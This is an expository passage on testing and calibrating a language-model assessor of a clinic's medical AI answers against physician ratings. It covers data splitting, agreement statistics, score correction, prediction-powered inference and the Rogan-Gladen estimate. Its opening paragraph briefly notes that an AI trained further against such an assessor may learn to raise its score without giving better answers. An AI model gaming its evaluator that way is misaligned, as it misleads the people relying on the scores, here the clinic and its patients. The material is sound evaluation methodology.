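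The clinic's table lacks the data for this route because it has only one answer to each of its 300 questions. The clinic would have to generate a second answer to every question and ask physicians to compare the two. That is worth doing if the clinic wants to choose the best of several drafts or train its AI further, though with further training the AI may learn to raise its score without giving better answers.

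### Dividing the data

Developers need a training set to build the assessor, a development set to choose between versions, and a test set for the final measurement. They should use the test set only once, because if they edit the prompt after seeing the results, the test answers become development data.

The size of each set depends on the route. To revise a prompt, the clinic can work with 100 answers and keep 200 for the test. If the assessor agrees with the physicians on 80% of those 200, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. With 60 test answers, it would be about 10 points. Training a small network takes more ratings, so the clinic might train on 200 answers, test on 100 and accept a less precise result.

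How answers are divided between training and test sets also matters. Singh and colleagues tested their judges on new answers to both training questions and unseen questions. On the mathematics problems, accuracy was lower for the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest judge, after DPO training on answers from older models, scored 76.6% on the training questions and 68.6% on the unseen ones. On a broader set of multiple-choice questions the drops were smaller, from about 1 to 5 percentage points. A test set containing only new answers to the training questions would not have revealed these drops.

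The clinic should therefore split its data by question and keep near-duplicates together. If 20 patients ask when they can shower after surgery, all 20 questions should go in either the training set or the test set. Developers can easily miss overlap between the two sets. Hashemi and colleagues kept each synthetic conversation in a single set, but their five assistants had all discussed the same 50 topics, so most test topics also appeared in the training data. Their test on real conversations largely avoided this problem because it drew topics from a much larger pool.

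All 300 answers in the clinic's table come from the same AI, so an assessor can learn that system's habits instead of medicine. For example, if the AI tends to apologise before it gives a poor answer, an assessor that rejects apologies would do well on the clinic's test set but fail if the clinic switched to an AI that never apologises. To check for this, the clinic could have another AI answer 50 of the test questions and ask the physicians to rate those answers too. A developer with data from several systems can leave one out of training and test the assessor on it.

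The same two physicians rated all the answers, including those in the test. High agreement with them might mean that the assessor judges as physicians generally do, or that it has learned the habits of these two. A third physician could rate 60 of the test answers in six hours. If the assessor agrees with her about as often as the first two physicians do, it has probably learned more than their habits. Hashemi and colleagues had no such test, because everyone who rated the real conversations had also supplied training data. Their network has no personal weights for a new rater, so its error without personal weights is probably a better guide to how well it would predict a new rater's judgements, though that version also trained on ratings from the people in the test.

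It is best to change one thing at a time. If the clinic tests new questions, a new AI and a new physician at once and agreement falls, it won't know which change caused the drop.

### Training on every rating or on the majority

When experts disagree, developers can train on each expert's rating or reduce the ratings to one verdict. Suppose five physicians judge an answer and three accept it. An assessor that predicts acceptance with probability *p* has a loss on the five ratings of

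$$-3\ln p - 2\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest at *p* = 0.6, the share of physicians who accepted. If the developer trains on the majority verdict alone, the loss is −ln *p*, which keeps falling until *p* reaches 1. The assessor then learns to treat this answer like one that all five accepted.

If the assessor is trained on every rating, it can predict the share of physicians who would reject an answer, which can't be recovered from a single verdict. The clinic can then choose the threshold that turns this share into a verdict, and make it strict for dangerous topics, such as withholding an answer if the assessor predicts that more than 20% of physicians would reject it. In pilot experiments, Hashemi and colleagues also found that models trained on the whole distribution of ratings predicted the average rating slightly better than models trained on the average directly.

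But some disagreement is error. If the two physicians who rejected the answer had misread a dose, the right target is 1, and training on all five ratings teaches the assessor to score a good answer too low. The clinic's records include a reason for each rating that changed in discussion, so the developer can train on the corrected rating when a physician fixed a mistake. If the two physicians still disagree, the developer can include the answer twice, once with each rating.

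Whether an assessor should also learn who gave each rating depends on what the raters were asked to judge. Separate weights for each annotator helped with user satisfaction, where annotators used the four-point scale in very different ways. Such weights would probably do little for yes-or-no medical criteria like those in HealthBench, where few physicians were consistently strict or lenient.

### How many expert ratings are enough

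To measure how their network improved with more data, Hashemi and colleagues trained it on growing portions of the 741 questionnaires and tested each version on the real conversations. The results became fairly stable once the network was trained on 80% of the data, or about 590 questionnaires.

That is close to the clinic's 600 ratings, but the clinic shouldn't rely much on the similarity. Each questionnaire contained up to nine ratings, and the curve flattens only over its last fifth, so it might rise again with more data. All the questionnaires also concerned the same 50 topics and five assistants, so the curve can't show what the network would have gained from more varied conversations.

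The published experiments give only rough orders of magnitude for how much training data the other routes need. In the RAND study, the prompts with the original rubric used no expert ratings for training, but people with the relevant knowledge had to write the rubrics. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their judges on 10,000 examples for one subject collection and 70,000 for the other, but didn't report results with fewer examples.

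The clinic can plot its own learning curve without using more physician time. It can train the small network on 50, 100 and then 150 answers, and measure the error each time on the same 50 development answers. If the error is still falling at 150, more ratings of the same kind should help. If it has levelled off, the clinic would do better to collect ratings on new kinds of questions or try a stronger language model.

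If the clinic buys more ratings, it can choose which answers to have rated. Hashemi and colleagues suggest choosing those where the network's prediction of a person's rating is least certain. These ratings should go only into the training set, because a test set full of difficult answers would make the assessor look worse than it is on the clinic's ordinary work.

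## Testing and calibrating the assessor

Suppose the clinic starts with the simplest method, which is to prompt a language model with the physicians' rubric as written. The clinic has not tuned anything on the ratings, so all 300 answers can serve as a test set. The assessor passes or fails each answer, and the clinic compares its verdicts with those the two physicians settled on.

| | Physicians pass | Physicians fail | Total |
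|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor passes | 210 | 33 | 243 |
| Assessor fails | 12 | 45 | 57 |
| Total | 222 | 78 | 300 |

The assessor agrees with the physicians on 255 of the 300 answers, or 85%. But 222 of the answers are good, so an assessor that passed everything would score 74%. This one passes 210 of the good answers (95%) but catches only 45 of the 78 bad ones (58%). It passes the other 33, and at that rate, about 1,100 bad answers would reach patients for every 10,000 answers a week.

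Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance. The physicians pass 74% of answers and the assessor passes 81%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.74 × 0.81 = 59.9% of answers and both would fail 0.26 × 0.19 = 4.9%, so they would agree on 64.9% by chance. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.649}{1 - 0.649} \approx 0.57$$

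A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa, like the raw percentage, counts both kinds of error equally. If the 33 and the 12 in the table changed places, agreement and kappa would stay the same, but the assessor would catch 45 of 57 failures, or 79%.

### Which statistic to use

Percent agreement often overstates how good a judge is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges on three public benchmarks. One benchmark, MT-Bench, contains 2,391 comparisons in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. The models matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51.

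Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. That can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement with a chance level of one third gives a kappa of 0.78. They exclude comparisons that people called ties from the percentages but apparently include them in the kappas, which probably explains much of the gap. Anyone comparing two such figures should first check that they cover the same items.

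Kappa also changes with the share of bad answers in the test. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) criticise kappa, raw agreement and the F1 score for this in *Balanced Accuracy*. F1 combines the share of failures caught (here 58%) with the share of rejections that were correct (45 of 57, or 79%), which gives 0.67 for failures. The same calculation gives 0.90 for passes. Balanced F1, also called macro-F1, averages the two scores. Balanced accuracy is simpler. It averages the share of good answers passed and the share of failures caught. The table shows what happens if the assessor keeps the same two error rates but the clinic's AI improves, so that only 10% of answers are bad.

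| Statistic | 26% of answers bad | 10% of answers bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 85% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Agreement rises and kappa falls, although the assessor recognises good and bad answers exactly as well as before. Balanced accuracy is therefore the best single number for comparing assessors across batches. It alone also determines how much the assessor shrinks differences between AI systems. If a share *x* of a system's answers is bad, the assessor rejects a share 0.58*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) of all its answers. A 10-point difference between two systems in the share of bad answers is therefore multiplied by 0.58 − 0.05, and becomes a difference of about 5 points in the assessor's scores.

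Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking AI systems in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for balanced F1 and 67.5% for raw agreement.

A clinic that blocks individual answers needs more than this average. In one of their real cases, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety policy. Judge A missed 20 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, but Judge B has the higher agreement. The better judge for blocking depends on whether catching 16 more violations is worth 64 more false alarms. No statistic can settle that, so the clinic should report the two error rates separately.

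Kappa is still useful for comparing how well the assessor agrees with a physician to how well two physicians agree with each other, because it treats neither rater as correct. Balanced F1 suits yes-or-no tests with few failures, where a developer wants to catch the failures without rejecting too much. Its scores are comparable only between test sets with similar shares of failures.

Scores on a scale need other statistics. Mean absolute error is the average distance, in points, between the assessor's score and the physicians'. The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between raters. Suppose physicians rate three answers 2, 3 and 4, and the assessor rates them 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the order and spacing match, but the mean absolute error is 1 point. The intraclass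 correlation is 0.67 in the version that counts constant differences as disagreement and 1 in the version that ignores them, so a developer has to name the version used.

### Comparing the assessor with the experts

Whether 85% is good also depends on how often physicians agree with each other. If the clinic's two physicians disagreed at the HealthBench rate, their first verdicts differed on 68 answers and matched on 232, or 77%. The assessor's figure is eight points higher, but the comparison is unfair because the assessor was scored against the settled verdicts, which contain fewer mistakes than one physician's first opinion.

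A fair comparison uses each physician's original ratings. Suppose the assessor matches 210 of the 232 unanimous verdicts. It necessarily agrees with exactly one physician on each of the 68 split answers. Its average agreement with a single physician is therefore (210 + 34)/300, or 81%, which is still slightly above the expert agreement baseline of 77%.

Even so, the assessor may be right less often than a physician, because any mistakes it shares with the physicians count as agreement. Its own mistakes may also be more serious. The agreement rate gives every disagreement the same weight, even if the physicians' 68 disagreements mostly concern completeness and tone while 4 of the 33 bad answers that the assessor passed recommend a dangerous dose.

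Norman and colleagues provide evidence that a model can match human preferences well but be poor at identifying correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models at matching human preferences on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons with objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, it ranked 20th, with a kappa of 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88 on JudgeBench, although its kappa on MT-Bench was only 0.02 higher than Llama's. The clinic can run a similar test by asking a pharmacist to insert wrong doses into 60 good answers. The clinic then knows which answers are wrong without relying on the panel.

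A consistent assessor isn't necessarily accurate either. Norman and colleagues had 17 of the models judge the same pairs repeatedly, and Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time when both orders were equally common. Developers who use comparisons should therefore show the assessor every pair in both orders. The researchers found almost no preference for longer answers, but they used only one comparison prompt, so the clinic should still test its own assessor for length bias.

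### Correcting the scores

So far the assessor has only passed or failed answers. If it also scores them from 1 to 5, the clinic can check whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers the assessor scores 4 also get an average rating of 4 from physicians. Suppose the clinic has equal numbers of answers at each of four scores and finds the average physician ratings in the second column below. The assessor's scores are too high throughout, and physicians rated the answers it scored 4 slightly lower than those it scored 3.

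| Assessor's score | Physicians' average | After shift | After linear correction | After isotonic correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

A shift subtracts the average difference, here 0.8, from every score. It needs few expert ratings because it estimates only one number. A linear correction also stretches or compresses the scale by fitting a straight line to the physicians' ratings, here 0.8 × score − 0.1.

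Isotonic correction requires only that a higher raw score never leads to a lower corrected one, so the corrected scores need not follow a straight line. It starts from the physicians' averages and, where a higher raw score has a lower average, gives the neighbouring scores the same corrected value. The averages for 3 and 4 are 2.8 and 2.4, so both scores become 2.6. This fits the sample best, but with few ratings it can also fit chance variation, which may be the reason for the dip at 4. The clinic should therefore fit every correction on some of the answers and test it on others.

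None of these methods can rank a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one, so a dangerous answer scored 5 will never fall below a safe answer scored 3.

An appendix to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a paper mainly about monitoring judges over time, tests this limit directly. Li had a cheap model score 1,200 chatbot responses on five qualities, fitted the three corrections on the first 600, and tested them on the rest. The reference was a stronger model from the same Gemini family, so the test shows how well correction brings one model's scores into line with another's, but not whether the corrected scores would match people's. The table shows how far the cheap model's scores exceeded the stronger model's on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the results of the linear correction.

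| Quality | Excess before correction | Correlation with stronger model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.13 | 0.81 | 19% |
| Correctness | +0.01 | 0.81 | 6% |
| Coherence | −0.02 | 0.63 | 16% |
| Complexity | +0.16 | 0.54 | 54% |
| Verbosity | +0.22 | 0.23 | 49% |

The corrections removed practically all the average excess on the new responses, and a simple shift accounted for most of the improvement. On verbosity, the error fell by half because the correction removed the cheap model's tendency to score too high, but the corrected scores still barely distinguished wordy responses from concise ones. With a correlation of 0.23, even the best straight line has an error only about 3% smaller than giving every response the average score, since √(1 − 0.23²) is 0.97. For helpfulness, the same calculation gives an error about 41% smaller, so those corrected scores are useful.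 The clinic should compare its corrected assessor with guessing the average as well as with the uncorrected assessor.

If the clinic turns scores into verdicts, it can also move the pass mark. A stricter mark might catch 60 of the 78 failures but pass only 182 of the 222 good answers. Agreement would fall from 85% to 81%, but the clinic would miss 23% of failures instead of 42%, so it may well prefer the stricter mark.

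### Calibrating stated confidence

A model can also give a confidence in its own verdict, which needs a separate check. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence match the physicians' verdicts. Suppose the assessor gives 95% confidence on 200 of the answers and 80% on the other 100. It matches the physicians on 180 of the first group (90%) and 75 of the second (75%). It is overconfident by five points in both groups, and the clinic can correct this the same way it corrects the scores.

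Calibrated confidence isn't necessarily useful. An assessor that gave 85% confidence on every answer would be perfectly calibrated on this table but wouldn't help decide which answers a physician should read. Confidence must also be higher for verdicts that are likely to be right than for those likely to be wrong.

Norman and colleagues couldn't test confidence because most providers in their study don't reveal the probabilities behind a model's output. A developer can instead train a second model to predict when the assessor will be wrong. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten language models that judged summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. For each judge, a small model used features such as length, readability and topic to predict whether the judge's score would fall within a set distance of the expert's. The system picked the most reliable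 judges for each text and weighted their scores by predicted reliability. The combined scores correlated better with human ratings than those of single judges or fixed panels. Ranking judges in this way doesn't require calibrated predictions. A clinic that wanted to send a physician every answer with a predicted reliability below 80% would still have to check that, when the prediction is 80%, the judge's score is close enough to the expert's about 80% of the time.

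### Finding the source of disagreement

Correction works on leniency, so it helps to know how much of the disagreement is leniency. The UK AI Security Institute has developed a statistical framework for this, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) set out in *Skewed Score*. It treats each score as the sum of several influences, which it estimates together. One version is

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{question}} + \beta_{\text{grader, question}}$$

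Here *φ* is the answer's position on a continuous hidden scale, which the framework divides into the scores that graders use. The grader term measures how lenient or strict each human or model is, the system term measures how good each AI system's answers are, and the question term measures how easy each question is. The last term shows whether a particular grader is unusually harsh or generous on a particular question. Other versions add a term for answer length, or one for each pairing of grader and AI system, which can show whether a model favours AI systems from its own family. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every term.

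Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework on simulated data, so their results illustrate the method but are not evidence about real assessors. In one example, human and model graders agree less than they would by chance. The estimates show that the humans consistently gave higher scores, while hardly any grader differed on particular questions. When the researchers removed each grader's average leniency, agreement rose substantially. Shifting each grader's scores by a constant would therefore fix most of that disagreement, but it would not help if the graders were equally lenient on average and disagreed about which answers were good.

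To tell whether the assessor favours the clinic's AI or is lenient in general, the clinic would need the extra answers from a second AI, and preferably a second assessor built on a different model family. The framework also uses the human scores as its standard, so it can show that the assessor is stricter than the physicians, but not whether the assessor is too strict or the physicians are too lenient.

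Dubois and colleagues also recommend deciding how small a difference must be not to matter. The clinic might choose a quarter of a point. It can then call the assessor equivalent to its physicians only if the whole range of plausible differences lies within that margin. Finding no clear difference isn't enough, because a small test often finds none.

### Setting an acceptance rule

An assessor can do well on average but badly on one group of answers. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, found that models were slightly stricter than teaching assistants on medium questions, but most were much more generous on difficult ones. Adjusting all scores by the same amount would make one of these errors worse.

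The differences can be much larger for safety. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on 242 customer-service conversations. On a measure of safety around irreversible actions, the human scores were 4.0 to 6.1 times the models' scores in telecoms, but only 1.2 to 1.8 times in retail. People and models nearly agreed on how efficiently the conversations went in both sectors. All three human annotators gave high telecoms safety scores, so the gap doesn't come from one unusual rater. These are ratios of averages, so they can't show how often a model misjudged a conversation.

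The clinic should therefore set separate thresholds for each type of error and each important group of questions. It should do so before testing, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose thresholds the assessor happens to meet. Suppose it wants to withhold answers automatically. Of the 78 failures, 24 were on medication questions, and physicians marked 15, across all question types, as dangerous.

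| Requirement | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | at least 90% | 95% (210 of 222) |
| Failures caught, all questions | at least 80% | 58% (45 of 78) |
| Failures caught, medication questions | at least 80% | 33% (8 of 24) |
| Dangerous answers caught | at least 95% | 73% (11 of 15) |

The assessor must meet every threshold, so its good result in the first row can't make up for its results in the other rows. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) likewise requires separate evidence for different qualities of a judge. One of its studies passed every test in one category but failed both strict tests of usefulness for the intended task.

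The rule also has to allow for chance. With 78 failures, the 58% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and even the top of that range, 69%, is below 80%. Fifteen dangerous answers are too few for the last row. Even if the assessor had caught all 15, it could still plausibly miss up to 18% of such answers in future. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. The clinic would have to collect dangerous answers on purpose or create some by inserting errors.

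This assessor isn't fit to decide alone which answers reach patients. It might meet the standard for another job, such as choosing which answers physicians read first, since 45 of the 57 answers it rejected were bad. If the developer revises the prompt to catch more medication errors, the physicians will have to rate new answers for the next test.

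## Estimating quality from many assessor scores and few expert ratings

The clinic can still use the assessor tested above to estimate what share of its AI's answers physicians would pass, even though the assessor isn't fit to withhold answers on its own. Suppose it scores 10,000 new answers and passes 80% of them. On the 300 answers that physicians also rated, the assessor passed 243 (81%) and the physicians passed 222 (74%), so the assessor's pass rate was 7 points too high. Subtracting those 7 points from 80% gives an estimate of 73%.

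### Correcting the average

This method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Write *f* for the assessor's verdict and *y* for the physicians', with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If *N* answers have only an assessor's verdict and *n* have both, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the assessor's average score on all the new answers, and the second is the average difference between the physicians' and the assessor's scores on the sample. The estimate will be right on average even if the assessor is very biased, because the bias enters the two terms with opposite signs. But the 300 answers have to be a random sample of the same kind of answers as the 10,000. The clinic also can't have tuned the assessor on them, or the correction would be too small.

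The two terms come from separate answers, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y-f)}{n}$$

The difference *y* − *f* is −1 on the 33 answers that only the assessor passed, +1 on the 12 that only the physicians passed, and 0 on the other 255, so its variance is 0.145. The variance of the estimate is 0.16/10,000 + 0.145/300, or about 0.0005, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The physicians' verdicts alone have a variance of 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, so without the assessor the standard error would be 2.5 points.

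To reach 2.2 points without the assessor's scores, the physicians would have to rate about 385 answers, 28% more than they did. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, calls this number the effective sample size. Two physicians rate each answer and each takes six minutes, so the 10,000 scores saved the clinic 17 hours of physician time.

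Scoring a million answers would lower the standard error only from 2.24 to 2.20 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 physician ratings. With only 1,000 scores, the standard error would be 2.54, no better than using the physician ratings alone. If the clinic had just 20 or 30 physician ratings, it shouldn't trust the formula for the margin of error. For small samples, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* points to bootstrap methods, which draw many new samples from the original one and measure how much the estimate varies.

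### The most an assessor can save

The formula above gives the assessor's verdicts full weight. If the assessor is poor, that adds more noise than it removes, and the clinic would do better to ignore it. A weight λ allows for this:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{sample}})$$

Setting λ = 0 gives the physicians' average, and setting λ = 1 gives the earlier formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, so the clinic can choose the weight that gives the smallest variance.

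Suppose assessor scores are so cheap that their average over all answers is practically certain. The variance is then that of *y* − λ*f*, divided by *n*. If σ_y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the two verdicts and *r* is their correlation, this is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda r\sigma_y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

It is smallest at λ = *r*σ_y/σ_f, where it equals σ_y²(1 − *r*²)/*n*. The physicians alone would have a variance of σ_y²/*n*. The assessor therefore multiplies the value of each expert rating by at most

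$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

The verdicts in the clinic's table have a correlation of .58, which gives a factor of 1.5. A correlation of .7 gives 2.0, and .9 gives 5.3. For 30 physician ratings to give an estimate as precise as 300 would, the correlation would have to be about .95.

For yes-or-no verdicts, using the best weight amounts to applying the experts' pass rate for each assessor verdict to the new answers. Physicians passed 86% of the answers that the assessor passed (210 of 243) and 21% of those it rejected (12 of 57). Applying these rates to the 8,000 new answers the assessor passed and the 2,000 it rejected gives 73% again, now with a standard error of 2.1 points.

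The clinic can also use the assessor's verdicts to choose which answers the physicians rate, by drawing a set number from those the assessor passed and a set number from those it rejected. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple sample drawn this way and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

### Correcting with the assessor's error rates

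An older correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the two rates from the clinic's test, under their medical names: sensitivity for the share of good answers passed (0.946) and specificity for the share of bad answers caught (0.577). If *p* is the share of new answers that the assessor passes, the corrected share is

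$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.80 + 0.577 - 1}{0.946 + 0.577 - 1} = 0.72$$

The denominator, 0.52, is called Youden's *J*. Because the assessor shrinks real differences in quality by this factor, the correction divides by it.

All the corrected estimates start from the physicians' 74% and differ only in how they adjust for the drop in the assessor's pass rate, from 81% on the sample to 80% on the new answers. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the full point, and the tuned version subtracts about 0.6 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides the drop by *J*, which is 0.52, and so subtracts 1.9 points. With 300 answers, a one-point drop could easily be chance, and this correction nearly doubles it.

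*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the variance of this estimate. Under that formula, the clinic's standard error is 3.7 points, so the clinic would do better to use the physicians' average alone.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Physician ratings with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor, uncorrected | 80% | 0.4 | – |
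| Physicians alone | 74% | 2.5 | 300 |
| Prediction-powered | 73% | 2.2 | 385 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 73% | 2.1 | 450 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 72% | 3.7 | 140 |

The uncorrected figure has by far the smallest standard error, but this measures only how precisely the clinic knows the assessor's pass rate.

For large random samples, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the Rogan-Gladen estimate is always less precise than the prediction-powered one unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human choices between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, using a tenth of the human choices and two language models' verdicts on the rest. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the best-weighted method. By the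 usual formula, the 41 to 49 human choices alone would give a width of about 0.24 to 0.26, so these judges, with a *J* of 0.14 to 0.46, apparently saved no human work.

The older correction works much better with a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so *J* was 0.84. The study then corrected the model's counts over 65,704 pairs, assuming that both rates stayed the same across them.

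At the other extreme, *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no defects in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimated defect rate of zero or less for that batch.

The main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen estimate is that the expert sample needn't contain the usual share of bad answers. Suppose the clinic has collected 150 good and 150 bad answers to measure both error rates well. The assessor passes 68% of them and the physicians pass 50%, so the prediction-powered correction would subtract 18 points, giving about 62%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would still be 72%, because it uses the error rates on good and bad answers separately.

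Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, confirmed this on comparisons between chatbot answers. When the share of wins in the rated sample was 30% or 70% instead of the true 51%, their score-based method was off by 14 points and Rogan-Gladen by less than one. When the sample matched the true share, their method's intervals were about a ninth as wide as Rogan-Gladen's, partly because it used the judge's graded scores and not just yes or no.

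The clinic can often avoid the choice. If it knows how heavily it oversampled bad-looking answers, it can weight each rating to undo the oversampling and use the more precise method. Rogan-Gladen also requires the bad answers in the sample to be as hard to recognise as those that patients receive. Wrong doses that a pharmacist has inserted may well be easier to recognise.

### When the system is as good as its assessor

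These savings shrink as the assessed system improves. Suppose the clinic's AI goes from 74% good answers to 90%, then 95%, while the assessor's two error rates stay the same. The assessor's scores become less correlated with the physicians' ratings. At 74%, the scores can multiply the value of each physician's rating by at most 1.5, and this limit falls to 1.35 at 90% and 1.2 at 95%.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a general limit on how many expert ratings a judge can save. Suppose the judge agrees with experts on at least 50% of the system's outputs, but this rate is no higher than the share of outputs that experts would pass. Then *r*² is at most one half and the factor 1/(1 − *r*²) is at most 2, so the judge saves at most half the expert ratings, however many outputs it scores.

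For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are bad and a judge makes 100 mistakes. If it misses 50 bad answers and rejects 50 good ones, only half of its 100 rejections are right. Then *r*² is 0.20, and each expert rating counts as much as 1.25 ratings would without the judge. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 bad answers and its 100 mistakes are all rejections of good ones. Then *r*² is 0.44, and each expert rating counts as much as 1.8. If the system improves and the judge's error rate still equals the system's, the best case approaches 2 but stays below it.

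The clinic's table doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because the assessor agrees with physicians on 85% of answers and only 74% of the answers are good. For judges that make fewer mistakes than the system, Dorner and colleagues proved a looser limit of 2/ε, where ε is the judge's mistakes divided by the system's. Here ε is 45/78, or 0.58, so the limit is 3.5. The correlation in the table allows only 1.5, so a large saving isn't guaranteed even when the theorem doesn't apply. If the AI improved and the assessor's error rates stayed the same, the condition would hold once about 91% of answers were good.

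Dorner and colleagues' proof covers pass-or-fail verdicts on a uniform random sample, and unbiased methods that use no information about a question except its verdicts. Under these conditions, they showed that no method beats the best-weighted prediction-powered estimate. They extended the factor of 2 to graded scores, but only for the prediction-powered method.

The condition is most likely to hold when judging an answer is about as hard as writing one. It can fail when judging is much easier than writing, when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or when a strong model judges a weak one. In experiments on multiple-choice questions with pass-or-fail scores, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the factor stayed below 2 for every model, though it came close for some.

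Other researchers have addressed the sampling assumption. Some methods divide the outputs into groups and correct each one separately, and others send experts the outputs for which the judge's scores are least certain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) handles the case where earlier human choices determine which models people compare next. The theorem doesn't cover these methods, so they don't refute it. When Dorner and colleagues tried grouping, adding the judge rarely reduced the number of expert ratings needed by more than half, compared with using experts alone on the same groups.

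### Reusing a correction for another system

A correction based on the assessor's errors on one AI can be wrong for another, although reusing it for every AI would save physicians much more time. Suppose the clinic tests a new AI that also gives 74% good answers but makes more fluent mistakes. The assessor now catches 40% of the bad answers instead of 58%, and passes 86% of all answers. With the old error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimate for the new AI is 83%, nine points too high. Subtracting the old 7 points instead gives 79%, still five points too high.

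*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a case in real data. When Mistral Large judged two small models' answers to biology questions, its *J* was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. Comparing the models with a reused Rogan-Gladen correction put the worse one ahead with apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each system before sharing a correction, which reduces the saving in expert ratings.

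Landesberg and Narayan designed Causal Judge Evaluation for this problem. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a more trusted rater scores a small share of one system's answers. The method fits a curve that predicts the trusted ratings from the judge's scores and, optionally, the answers' length, then applies that curve to the other systems. Before relying on a system's corrected average, the user gets trusted ratings for a new sample of about 50 to 200 of its answers. If these differ on average from the curve's predictions, the user either refits the curve for that system or doesn't report a figure.

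The test used 4,961 user prompts and five systems, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The trusted rater was GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, so the results show how well one model's scores predict another's. With GPT-5 ratings for 5% of one system's answers, the method put 99% of the pairs of systems in the right order. The average over all sample sizes and shares was 94%. Evaluating five systems cost $4.05 instead of $55.00, about 14 times less, and evaluating one system cost 8.8 times less.

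These savings don't contradict the limit of 2. Landesberg and Narayan compare their cost with that of having GPT-5 rate every answer, while Dorner and colleagues count the expert ratings that would give the same precision. A clinic whose physicians rate only 5% of its answers saves 95% of their rating time with or without an assessor. The $4.05 also leaves out the checks on the other four systems. Checking each with 200 ratings would add $1.76 and reduce the saving to a factor of about 9.5.

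The checks are necessary because the curve can fail on a new system. It held for three of the other systems, including a larger model and one with a different prompt. For the fifth, which had instructions to give poor and confusing answers, it overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the users' prompts were the same. That system still correctly ranked last, but its score was useless. The checks can also miss smaller errors. In the clinic's example, the correction for the new AI should be nearly 12 points instead of 7. A check on 50 answers would have a standard error of about 6 points, and one on 200 about 3, so either could easily miss the difference.

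### Why a correct average doesn't make single verdicts safe

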